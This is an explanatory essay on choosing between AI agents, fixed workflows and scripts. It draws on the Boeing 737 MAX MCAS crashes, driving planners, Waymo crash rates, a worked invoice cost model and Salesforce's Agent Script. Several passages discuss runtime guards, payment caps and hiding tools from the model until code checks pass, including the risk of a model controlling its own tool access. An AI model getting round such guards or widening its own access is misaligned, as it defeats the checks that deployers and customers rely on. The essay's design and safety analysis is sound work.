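Auto GCAS had three advantages that many tasks lack. Its designers could define the danger precisely, the aircraft could measure how close the danger was, and a climb was almost always safe. A guard without reliable measurements can itself be dangerous, as when automatic software on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on readings from a faulty sensor.

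Some ordinary tasks meet these conditions in part:

| Task | Condition a guard can check | Safe state | Harm it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing new software | The error rate stays below 1% | The previous version | Faults that raise no errors; data the new version has deleted |
| Paying refunds | The day's total stays below a cap | Requests wait for a clerk | Refunds that customers do not deserve |
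| Converting records to a new format | Every record is present and valid | The old, slower program | Wrong values in the right format |
| Answering customers | The reply goes only to the person who wrote | The reply stays a draft | False promises |
| Giving legal advice | None that code can check | A lawyer writes it | Bad advice |

Software releases are the closest match, because programs can measure errors within minutes and restore the old version. The Azure network already does this with health checks and automatic rollbacks.

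The refund cap needs the same allowance for delay as the car. Suppose the shop's limit is $5,000 a day, no refund exceeds $200, and the running total updates after every five refunds. The agent could pay out another $1,000 between updates, so the guard has to stop it once the total passes $4,000. This limits the shop's daily loss, but the agent can still issue incorrect refunds within the cap.

An agent doing office work can usually be stopped safely, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. A refund request, for example, can wait until morning. But stopping an agent halfway through a job such as moving a database or repairing an outage can be unsafe, so the guard for such a job needs a tested way to finish or undo the work.

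The greater difficulty is that much of the harm in office work comes from what a message means, which simple code cannot measure. A second language model could judge the replies, but nobody can verify it the way engineers verify a braking rule. It may still catch many mistakes, as Anthropic's command reviewer did, but safety would no longer rest on a simple, proven component.

Where a guard is possible, the shop could set its threshold much as the Air Force did. It could replay several months of refunds, ask its clerks when they would have stepped in, and compare those times with the last moment when stepping in would have helped. For a run of suspicious refunds, the two may be an hour apart. A single e-mail can't be stopped once the agent sends it, so the guard has to check it beforehand.

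## When simple rules are not the safer choice: driving and the Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers let a simple controller take over from a complex one because they can verify the simple one. But a simple mechanism can still be unsafe. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a short, fixed rule acted on false sensor readings and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Driving raises a different problem, because a rule can work exactly as its programmers intended and still handle traffic badly.

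### A short rule with a bad input

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in response to a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines did not fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. The control column also resisted the pilot less smoothly than US rules require, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Small metal vanes on the wings did not solve the problem, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

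MCAS, a control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, followed a simple rule, with no learning or randomness. If a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up, and the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser (the small horizontal wing at the tail) to push the nose down. The aircraft had a sensor for that angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them.

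In October 2018, mechanics replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with one that was misaligned by about 21 degrees, according to the official Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). On 29 October, after the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as they tried to bring it back up. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and all 157 people on board died.

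Comparing the two sensors' readings would have exposed the fault on both flights. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to use both sensors, so the safer version of the rule is slightly more complicated than the one that failed.

### How the authority of MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and it acted only at high speeds, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft's certification, Boeing responded to poor handling near a stall at lower speeds. It extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. The House committee's account shows how many chances the company had to reconsider the design:

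| Date | Event | Boeing's response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to react to an unintended activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | It never tells the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or airline pilots |
| June 2013 | Staff worry that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training | They decide to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system |
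| December 2015 | An engineer asks whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble | It keeps the single sensor |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful version | Hours later, the company asks the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual; the FAA official agrees, unaware of the change |
| June 2016 | A test pilot finds MCAS countering his adjustments, and an engineer asks about faulty readings | A review meeting decides that no redesign is needed for faulty readings |

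One engineer answered the question about faulty readings by writing that MCAS "shuts down immediately", but it did not shut down on either of the flights that crashed.

The 2.5-degree limit also applied to each activation, not to the total movement. A shop would make the same mistake if it capped each refund at $200 but let its script refund the same order every minute. According to the aviation website AirlineRatings, Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had classed an unintended activation as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" in its safety assessment. Because of that classification, Boeing did not test the full 2.5-degree movement at low speed in a simulator or examine repeated false activations.

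Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unintended activation as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they already knew, and respond within four seconds. But a faulty sensor set off other warnings too, including a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which the House committee cites, found that Boeing had not evaluated how pilots would react to all of these at once.

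An international group of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the wider use of MCAS. Boeing told the committee that it had mentioned the change to the FAA many times, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in test flights. Both accounts can be true. The international group concluded that information about MCAS had reached separate parts of the FAA in fragments, so it was hard for anyone there to see what the whole system could do.

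Pilots could switch off the motor that moved the stabiliser, but this was a weak safeguard because an off switch helps only if someone uses it while the system can still recover. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same misaligned sensor. An extra pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving, and the captain switched the motor off. When he switched it back on, the nose dropped again, so he turned it off and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The crew who died the next day did not work out that they needed to switch off the motor, and neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS. The Ethiopian crew did use the switch, but then reported that the manual adjustment was not working.

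The rule was not the only cause of the Lion Air crash. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors and that Boeing's part in it would not have caused the crash without other factors. KNKT also found poor coordination between the pilots and could not confirm that the mechanics had successfully tested the replacement sensor. But a safe design has to allow for an ordinary maintenance error and a confused crew.

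Boeing already had a milder version of MCAS on the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft. It took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick. The two versions worked in much the same way, so the difference in risk came mainly from the sensor readings they used and how much control they had over the aircraft.

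A simple rule is easy to predict only for someone who knows its current limits, where its data come from and what else will be happening when it acts. A deployer should therefore repeat the safety assessment whenever a mechanism gains authority, even if the code barely changes. A reviewer who looked only at the complexity of the software would see no reason to stop an edit that replaced 0.6 with 2.5.

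### A rule-based planner that beat learned ones

MCAS shows that a simple rule can be dangerous, but not that a learned system would have done better. Driving allows a more direct comparison because researchers have tested rule-based and learned planners on the same task. A *planner* chooses a car's path and speed after other software has identified the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians around it.

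nuPlan is a large collection of real driving data with a simulator for testing planners. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path and the benchmark compares it with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the planner's decisions, so each one changes the situation it faces next. The closed-loop test is closer to real driving, since a planner can match a human's path well at each moment and still steer a car off the road through small errors that add up.

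Dauner and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that rule-based planning did very well in the closed-loop test, while learned planners that imitate human drivers did poorly without further work. Their own planner builds on the Intelligent Driver Model, an established formula for following the car ahead. When both cars are travelling at the same speed, the formula is

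acceleration = maximum acceleration × [1 − (speed ÷ target speed)⁴ − (desired gap ÷ actual gap)²]

Suppose a car is doing 10 metres per second, its target speed is 15, and the desired gap at its current speed is 17 metres. If the car ahead is 34 metres away, the bracket comes to about 0.55, so the car speeds up at 55% of its maximum rate. If the car ahead is 17 metres away, the bracket comes to about −0.2, so the car slows gently. A further term makes the car brake harder when it is catching up with the one ahead.

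One reason for the result is that this formula corrects its own errors. If the car drifts too close, the last term grows and the car slows down. A planner trained to imitate people learns mostly from examples of good driving, so a small mistake may put it in a situation that is rare in its training data, where its next decision may be worse.

The rule was weaker at predicting where a human driver would go over the next several seconds, so Dauner and colleagues added a learned component in a version called PDM-Hybrid. This component corrects only the more distant points on the planned path, which limits its influence on what the car does next. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) calls PDM-Hybrid extremely simple and reports that it won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against many competitors.

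The win is good evidence for trying the simple method first, but the test left out much of what makes driving hard. The planner needs detailed maps and accurate information about nearby objects, which a real car may not have. It cannot change lanes, and Dauner and colleagues report that attempts to do so often ended in collisions while the car was between lanes. They used a single simulator, in which objects could suddenly appear in front of a car that had got ahead of the original human driver.

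The ranking also applies only to the learned planners of 2023 and may no longer hold in late 2026. In software repair, agents overtook a fixed workflow within about a year as models improved.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

Robotaxis provide evidence from real streets. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the best-documented service. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. The study covers about 50 million miles that Waymo cars drove with nobody at the wheel before the end of 2024.

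The main difficulty was counting the same kinds of crash for both groups. US regulators required robotaxi companies to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers often report nothing. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 company reports to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have called the police after 159 of them. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo car without a driver.

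That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, with motorways excluded for both. At the human rate, drivers would have had about 203 crashes over Waymo's distance, so the reduction is 68%. Waymo's miles are split among the four cities differently from human drivers' miles, but this has little effect on the result: applying each city's human rate to Waymo's mileage there gives about 192 expected crashes and a reduction of 67%.

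| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead (two vehicles) | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind (two vehicles) | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
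| Causing a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

The overall result is strong, but the figures for pedestrians and cyclists are based on so few crashes that Waymo's true rate could be well below the human one or well above it. The absence of deaths is also weak evidence. Human drivers in these areas were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or 1.1 over Waymo's distance, so average human drivers covering that distance would have no fatal crash about a third of the time.

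Some of the difference may come from where and how the cars operate. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland and other places that Waymo did not serve. Waymo's advantage was 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix. Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to be injured. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 had nobody inside.

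Other choices in the study probably bias the comparison against Waymo. The researchers counted every "maybe" as a crash that someone would have reported, and they left out the many crashes that human drivers fail to report. But the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo drives as well as a careful person. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer "on a limited scale".

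Studies using other methods also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Waymo's peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it found 96% fewer crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. The cyclist figure is much more favourable than IIHS's, possibly because the two studies count different crashes. IIHS included any cyclist crash that someone would have reported, whereas the figures on Waymo's safety page cover only those with injuries.

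Waymo's newer totals cover more than 220 million miles through March 2026. EVwire's *Waymo safety update 220 million miles 94 percent fewer crashes* reports 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. Those figures imply about three such crashes, compared with an expected 48. Even if the benchmark were considerably wrong, there would still be a reduction.

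### Why the record does not settle rules against learning

All these studies compare Waymo with human drivers, not a learned driver with a rule-based one. Waymo has also described its system as a combination of a large learned model that interprets the scene and proposes paths, and a separate layer that checks a path before the car follows it. This resembles runtime assurance, although a check on a path through city traffic is much harder to verify than a braking rule. The crash rate reflects the whole system, including the sensors, the maps and the staff who can advise a car remotely, so it cannot show how much the learned planner or the checks contributed.

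Tesla has moved further from hand-written rules. In 2024 it replaced much of the explicit code for city driving in its Full Self-Driving software with a neural network that is trained on video of human driving and turns camera images into steering and braking commands. Comparing Tesla's crash rates before and after that change could be informative, but only with similar roads, similar drivers and complete crash reports for both versions.

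Comparing Tesla with Waymo is even harder because Tesla sold its software to drivers who had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Its crash record therefore reflects the drivers' interventions and mistakes as well as the network's mistakes. A bad planner with an alert driver could have the same crash rate as a good planner with an inattentive one. The Waymo figures in the IIHS study cover only driverless cars on city streets within fixed areas.

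Missing mileage data is another obstacle. US rules require companies to report crashes involving automated cars but not the distance those cars travel, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage. They recommend requiring monthly mileage reports for each location, with separate figures for cars with and without a human supervisor. Even with those reports, the two companies' cars would differ in their sensors and maps as well as their planners. To isolate the effect of rules, a company would have to run two planners in identical cars on the same routes.

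### Where rules lose in traffic

The evidence suggests which parts of driving suit rules. Following a car in a lane depends mainly on two speeds and a gap, which a formula can handle. Merging into a busy lane depends on whether the driver behind will make room, and that driver is watching the merging car to decide. If six nearby road users can each yield or continue, there are 64 combinations, and the right one may change within a second. A cautious rule can allow merging only when the gap is large, but the car may then wait indefinitely in heavy traffic. Programmers would struggle to list the cases, but a learned planner can be trained on records of human driving, which contain many examples of such negotiations.

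Rules also need inputs that someone can define. "Stop for a person in the road" is clear, but no programmer can specify which pixel patterns show a person, especially one pushing a bicycle or lying under a blanket. Cars therefore use learned models for recognition even when rules plan the route. If recognition fails, even a verified braking rule will receive wrong data, as MCAS did. The simple planner in nuPlan avoided this problem because the benchmark gave it a list of the objects around it.

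The last difficulty is finding a safe state. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 28 happened while its car was stationary. Many of these may have been unavoidable, since cars have to stop at red lights. Human drivers also suffered more rear-end collisions per mile. But a car that stops in a moving lane whenever it is unsure creates a hazard for the vehicles behind it.

Pulling over is often a better fallback, but not always. In October 2023, a collision with another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. Staying still would have been safer. A car that always uses the same fallback will sometimes make the wrong choice. To choose between them, it has to recognise what has just happened, which is the hardest part of the task to reduce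 to a simple rule.

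## Comparing the options with numbers: a worked example

Suppose a company receives 40,000 supplier invoices a month. Each takes 20 steps to process, including reading the total, finding the purchase order, checking the supplier's bank details and scheduling the payment. The company could give the whole job to an agent. It could build a workflow in which code performs 17 of the steps and a language model performs the three that involve reading. Or it could write a script that handles 80% of the invoices and passes the rest to clerks. The figures about the company are assumptions for illustration, but the model prices and research results are real.

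### How errors compound

If an invoice comes out right only when every step is right, and the steps fail independently, then

chance of a correct invoice = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀

where each p is the chance that one step is right. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, give this formula for any sequence of model and non-model components, and state that it assumes "independent failures across agents". For the three options, it gives:

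| Option | Assumed accuracy per step | Correct invoices | Wrong invoices a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 99.5% for all 20 steps | 90.5% | 3,816 of 40,000 |
| Workflow | 99.5% for 3 model steps, 99.99% for 17 coded steps | 98.3% | 664 of 40,000 |
| Script | 99.99% for all 20 steps | 99.8% of the 80% it covers | 64 of 32,000 |

The clerks handle the other 8,000 invoices. If they get 1% wrong, the script and the clerks together make 144 mistakes a month.

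The three model steps cause about 90% of the workflow's errors, so more work on the coded steps would prevent few of them. Yang and Zhu's main result deals with a related problem, how to divide a limited number of output tokens among several model steps. In their numerical example, the best division gives more tokens to the steps that improve slowly.

An accuracy of 99.5% per step would be optimistic for poor scans. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 5,680 invoices with degraded text and hundreds of layouts. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 80.0% of the key fields exactly, and a script that searched for fixed text patterns extracted 20.3%. The assumed figures therefore fit a company whose suppliers mostly send legible invoices in regular formats.

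### When the steps are not independent

The product formula does not account for errors being corrected. When two components check each other's work over several rounds, and both have to be right each time, Yang and Zhu multiply by both reliabilities again for every round, so extra checking can only make the calculated result worse. But a real agent may notice that a total does not match the purchase order and reread the invoice.

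*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model that includes repair, in which a run at each step is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond recovery. Suppose the invoice agent has a 0.5% chance per step of making an error, and an existing error has a 5% chance per step of becoming permanent. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of repairing the error, 97.0% of invoices end up correct, compared with 90.5% without repair. With a 50% chance of repair, the figure is 98.3%, the same as for the workflow.

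Agents often repair less than that. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the error in 38.5%. With a 30.5% recovery rate, the invoice agent would get 93.4% right. It might do better, because recovery depended on the task and on feedback from the environment, and code can give the agent clear feedback by comparing totals.

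Errors also cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next one about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. The effect on the invoices depends on what the 99.5% measures. If it is the average accuracy over all 800,000 steps in a month, the agent makes 4,000 wrong steps. They would spoil 3,816 invoices if they occurred independently, but only 400 if they came in clusters of ten, each within a single invoice.

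If the company instead measured 99.5% on short tests, the success rate on the full job could be lower than the formula predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33.0%, but the model solved 22.2%. Average success across all ten models in the study fell from 76.3% on the short tasks to 50.5% on the longer ones, a smaller drop than the formula predicts. Because the formula's prediction can be too high or too low, a deployer should measure how many whole invoices come out right.

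A script's errors can be even more concentrated. An average of 64 errors a month could come from a single bug that appears once every ten months and misreads all 640 of one supplier's invoices that month because nobody notices until the month ends. If a clerk notices within a working day, the bug affects only about 30 invoices.

### A month's costs

The expected cost of each option is

model charges + building and upkeep + clerks' time + (wrong invoices × cost of each)

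Assume that the agent costs $24,000 to build, the workflow $48,000 and the script $72,000, with each cost spread over 24 months. Their monthly upkeep is $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000 respectively. A clerk's work on one invoice costs $3, and a mistake costs $20 on average to find and correct.

To estimate the model charges, we assume 30,000 tokens per invoice for the agent and 3,000 for the workflow, the midpoints of Malik's ranges for agent and hybrid runs. We also assume that nine-tenths of the tokens are input. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the model charge per invoice is 16.8 cents with the agent and 1.7 cents with the workflow.

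| Monthly cost | Agent | Workflow | Script and clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model charges | $6,720 | $672 | $0 |
| Building and upkeep | $3,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Clerks' time | $0 | $0 | $24,000 |
| Mistakes | $76,320 | $13,280 | $2,880 |
| Total | $86,040 | $18,952 | $33,880 |

The workflow is the cheapest. Mistakes account for most of the agent's cost, and model charges for only 8%. Switching to the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 would cut those charges to $168 a month, but a fall in accuracy from 99.5% to 99.45% per step would cancel the saving. Giving the agent the 50% chance of repair described above would have a much larger effect, reducing its total cost to about $23,400.

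The tenfold difference in tokens is only an estimate. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) compared a fixed sequence of steps with a model-controlled one for translating old business software. In the category with the widest gap, a successful translation cost about $40 with the fixed sequence and over $140 with the model-controlled one. Applying that smaller ratio to the invoices would add about $1,250 to the workflow's monthly cost and leave the ranking unchanged.

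An average of $20 also hides how much the cost varies between kinds of mistake. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) tested rules and agents on auditing the records of synthetic Brazilian companies, and priced each kind of mistake separately. A missed defect cost the legal penalty, multiplied for some defects by the probability of a tax audit, and a false alarm cost 250 reais of staff time. On clean scans, mistakes by a strong set of rules cost an average of 108 reais per company, compared with 5,699 for the best agent. On noisy scans, the averages were 4,937 for the rules and 5,986 for the agent, a difference that could be due to chance.

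In a later test on 60 companies, adding an agent to the rules found 9 more real defects but raised 123 false alarms. The agent lowered the average cost only if a false alarm cost less than about 581 reais. Using the same model only to transcribe the scanned pages for the rules was better. It cost less than the combination of rules and agent for 54 companies and more for none. These results are exploratory and probably overstate how well the rules work, because the records were artificial and the researchers added four of the rules after the first results. They still support using the model to transcribe the pages and leaving the decisions to code.

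### The volume at which a script pays for itself

Trooskens and colleagues calculate a break-even point by dividing the tokens a model uses to write a program by the tokens the program saves on each run. In their test of calling software functions, that was 9,600 ÷ 552, or about 17 runs. By this measure, almost any repeated task is worth turning into code, but the calculation leaves out the time people spend specifying, checking and maintaining the program.

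In their dollar comparison, which includes some running costs, the program is 40 times cheaper at a million runs a month. But they price Claude Opus 4.5 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Anthropic lists it at $5 and $25, which reduces the ratio to about 15.

For the invoices, suppose the company already runs an agent and would keep it for the cases the script can't handle. The script costs $7,000 a month to build and maintain, so

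break-even volume = $7,000 ÷ saving per covered invoice

The table counts only the saving in model charges. It adds prices from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Agent's model charge per invoice | Covered invoices a month to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0042 | 1,670,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.084 | 83,000 |
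| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.168 | 42,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.336 | 21,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.42 | 17,000 |

With 32,000 covered invoices a month, the savings on model charges alone would pay for the script if the agent ran on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, but not if it ran on one of the cheaper models.

Including the cost of mistakes changes the answer. Compared with the Opus agent, the script saves about $2.04 per covered invoice and breaks even at about 3,400 covered invoices a month. Compared with the workflow, it saves about 31 cents and breaks even at about 22,700, which at 80% coverage means about 28,300 invoices in total. The company handles more than that, so it could do better than any of the three original options with a cascade that sends regular invoices to the script first and the rest to the workflow, for about $16,100 a month.

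That result assumes the workflow makes mistakes as often on regular invoices as on difficult ones. If it gets only 1% of the regular ones wrong, the break-even point rises to about 39,600 covered invoices a month, and the script is no longer worth building.

### Rare, large losses

The $20 average leaves out rare disasters, such as paying a fraudster or deleting the ledger. Multiplying the loss by its probability doesn't help much when nobody knows the probability. The company should instead begin with the most that one run could pay out or delete.

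Suppose the agent can make any payment up to the bank's limit of $250,000, while the workflow's code blocks anything above $10,000. The script pays about 1,500 invoices a night, averaging $500 each, so a bug that paid them all twice would cost about $750,000. The script has the fewest expected mistakes, but it also has the largest possible loss until someone caps the nightly total.

Testing cannot replace such a cap. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n (the *rule of three*). After 3,000 runs without a failure, the company can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. At 40,000 invoices a month, that still allows about 40 failures, and if each could lose $10,000, the company could lose $400,000 a month. To reduce that limit to $4,000, it would need 300,000 runs without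 a failure, or seven and a half months of invoices.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that seeing no cases does not show that a treatment is harmless. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so 3,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.15%.

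The rule also requires the test cases to resemble the live ones. Three thousand invoices from ten suppliers reveal little about invoices from an eleventh, and an attacker will look for an input that the tests missed.

If the bank's confirmation gets lost, an agent may try again and pay the invoice twice. An inexpensive fix is to attach a unique reference to every change so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which this cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Code rather than the agent should build the reference, using the supplier and invoice numbers, because the agent may write its second request differently.

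### Which assumptions reverse the choice

Among the three original options, the workflow stops being the cheapest at these values, with everything else unchanged:

| Assumption | Starting value | Value that reverses the choice | Cheapest option then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a mistake | $20 | Above $49 | Script and clerks |
| Script's coverage | 80% | Above 92% | Script and clerks |
| Clerk's cost per invoice | $3 | Below $1.13 | Script and clerks |
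| Agent's accuracy on whole invoices | 90.5% | Above 98.8% | Agent |
| Share of invoices the workflow can't handle | 0% | Above 4%, if the agent has a 50% chance of repair per step | Agent |

The cost of a mistake deserves the most attention, because it is hard to estimate and recovering an overpayment could plausibly cost $49. The table omits model prices because even doubling them would add only $672 to the workflow's cost.

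The row on the agent's accuracy unfairly favors the agent. To reach 98.8% without repair, the model would have to get 99.94% of steps right, and using the same model in the workflow would cut the workflow's cost to about $8,400. The last row is a better argument for an agent. If more than about 4% of invoices involve disputes, split deliveries or other problems that the workflow has to pass to clerks, an agent that often repairs its own errors could be cheaper. This assumes that the agent handles these invoices as well as ordinary ones, which the company would have to test.

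### When to review the choice

The company should write down its starting figures and decide in advance which changes will prompt a new comparison.

Falling coverage is easy to measure. With clerks as the backup, each percentage point of lost coverage costs about $1,260 a month, so the company might review the script if coverage stays below 75% for two weeks. With the workflow as the backup, the script stops paying for itself when coverage falls to about 57%. A sudden fall may mean only that a large supplier has changed its format and the script needs a repair.

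A rise in overrides, where a clerk corrects the system's result, can show that accuracy has fallen. Clerks could check 500 randomly chosen invoices a month. The workflow would normally get about eight wrong, and if its accuracy hadn't changed, it would get 16 or more wrong in only about 1% of months.

The company should track the model charge per correct invoice as well as the list price. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July. A cut that size multiplies the break-even volume on model charges by five. Costs can also rise without a change in list price. Anthropic warns that Claude 4.7 and later models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones.

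New models can change accuracy too. Fable 5.2 costs less than Fable 5.1 and scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 31.4% for Fable 5.1. After a release like that, the company could retest all the options on the same 1,000 past invoices.

The task may also change, for instance when the company starts buying from another country or when new suppliers account for more than 5% of invoices. The system's authority may change too, as it did with MCAS. Raising the workflow's payment limit from $10,000 to $50,000 would multiply its largest possible loss by five, and none of the monthly figures would show the increase.

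## What competition does to deployers who choose less capable systems

The company in the invoice example has a selfish reason to prefer a workflow, which costs $18,952 a month while the agent costs $86,040. The lower cost also gives the company an advantage over a rival that uses an agent. Choosing a less capable system is harder when the more capable one wins customers.

Suppose the online shop could settle complaints at any hour with an agent, and the faster service would bring in $5,000 a month more profit than a workflow would. The agent would also cause $8,000 a month more harm, through wrong refusals and leaked addresses. If only $2,000 of that harm comes back to the shop as refunds, fines or lost custom, the shop gains $3,000 by choosing the agent while its customers lose $6,000. A shop that chose the workflow would earn less than its rivals. In general, restraint pays when

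share of the extra harm that the deployer bears × extra harm > extra profit

Here the shop would have to bear more than 62.5% of the harm before the workflow became the better choice. Competition therefore favours the weaker mechanism when deployers pay for their own mistakes and notice them quickly, as with overpaid invoices. It favours the stronger one when customers can compare speed and features but not risks before they buy, or when the harm falls on someone else.

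Expectations also push companies toward agents. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of business leaders expected nearly half of their processes to be redesigned around agents within four years, though only 16% said they were prepared. The technology services company Kyndryl spent its first year counting its agents, which its chief information officer now regards as a poor measure. Counting agents gives a company a reason to build one even where a script would do.

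Preparing for agents can also make them less necessary. Lorica found that companies often had to clean up their data and document their processes before they could put agents into production. Once someone has documented a process, a programmer can turn its regular parts into code.

### Salesforce and its scripts

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, built its marketing around AI agents and then found them unreliable. Its main AI product, Agentforce, lets businesses build agents for jobs such as customer service. By December 2025, Agentforce had 9,500 paid deals, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025).

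Around the same time, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. One of them, Sanjana Parulekar, said the company had had "more trust in the LLM a year ago", as quoted by Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*

According to Salesforce's guide for software architects, a language model made every decision in the earlier version, so the same request could take different routes on different days. Even a simple exchange needed at least three calls to the model, and longer tasks needed five or more. Companies in regulated industries also had trouble with audits, because compliance reviewers would not accept "the agent decided" as an explanation.

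The new version, generally available since February 2026, uses a language called Agent Script. A developer writes some instructions as logic, which runs as code, and others as prompts, which a model interprets. In the guide's example of a bank transfer, code checks that the customer has supplied both accounts and a valid amount, compares the amount with the transfer limit and looks up the balance. The model can't see the transfer tool until all the checks have passed, much as in Iyer and Babu's gate. Code also supplies the account numbers and the amount, so the model can't alter them when it calls the tool.

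The model still interprets what customers want, writes the replies, handles ambiguous requests and chooses among the tools it can see. If a transfer exceeds the limit, for example, the model can discuss alternatives with the customer but can't waive the limit. The result is a workflow in which the developer decides how many steps are agent-like.

A rule written in code may not run when the developer expects. Agent Script has a block for checks after the model responds, but the platform skips it if a tool is set to show its result directly to the customer. Another block runs before the model and again after every tool call, so a command there that writes a record could write it several times. The guide also warns developers never to let the model set the variable that reveals a tool, because the model would then control its own access to that tool. A bank would need to test these cases before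 relying on its script.

Salesforce denied that it was retreating. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan that the aim was more control, and that models struggle to follow complex processes consistently. "In industries like financial services or healthcare, 90% consistency is not okay," he said. The two accounts are compatible, because Salesforce can remain enthusiastic about language models and still trust them with fewer steps than before.

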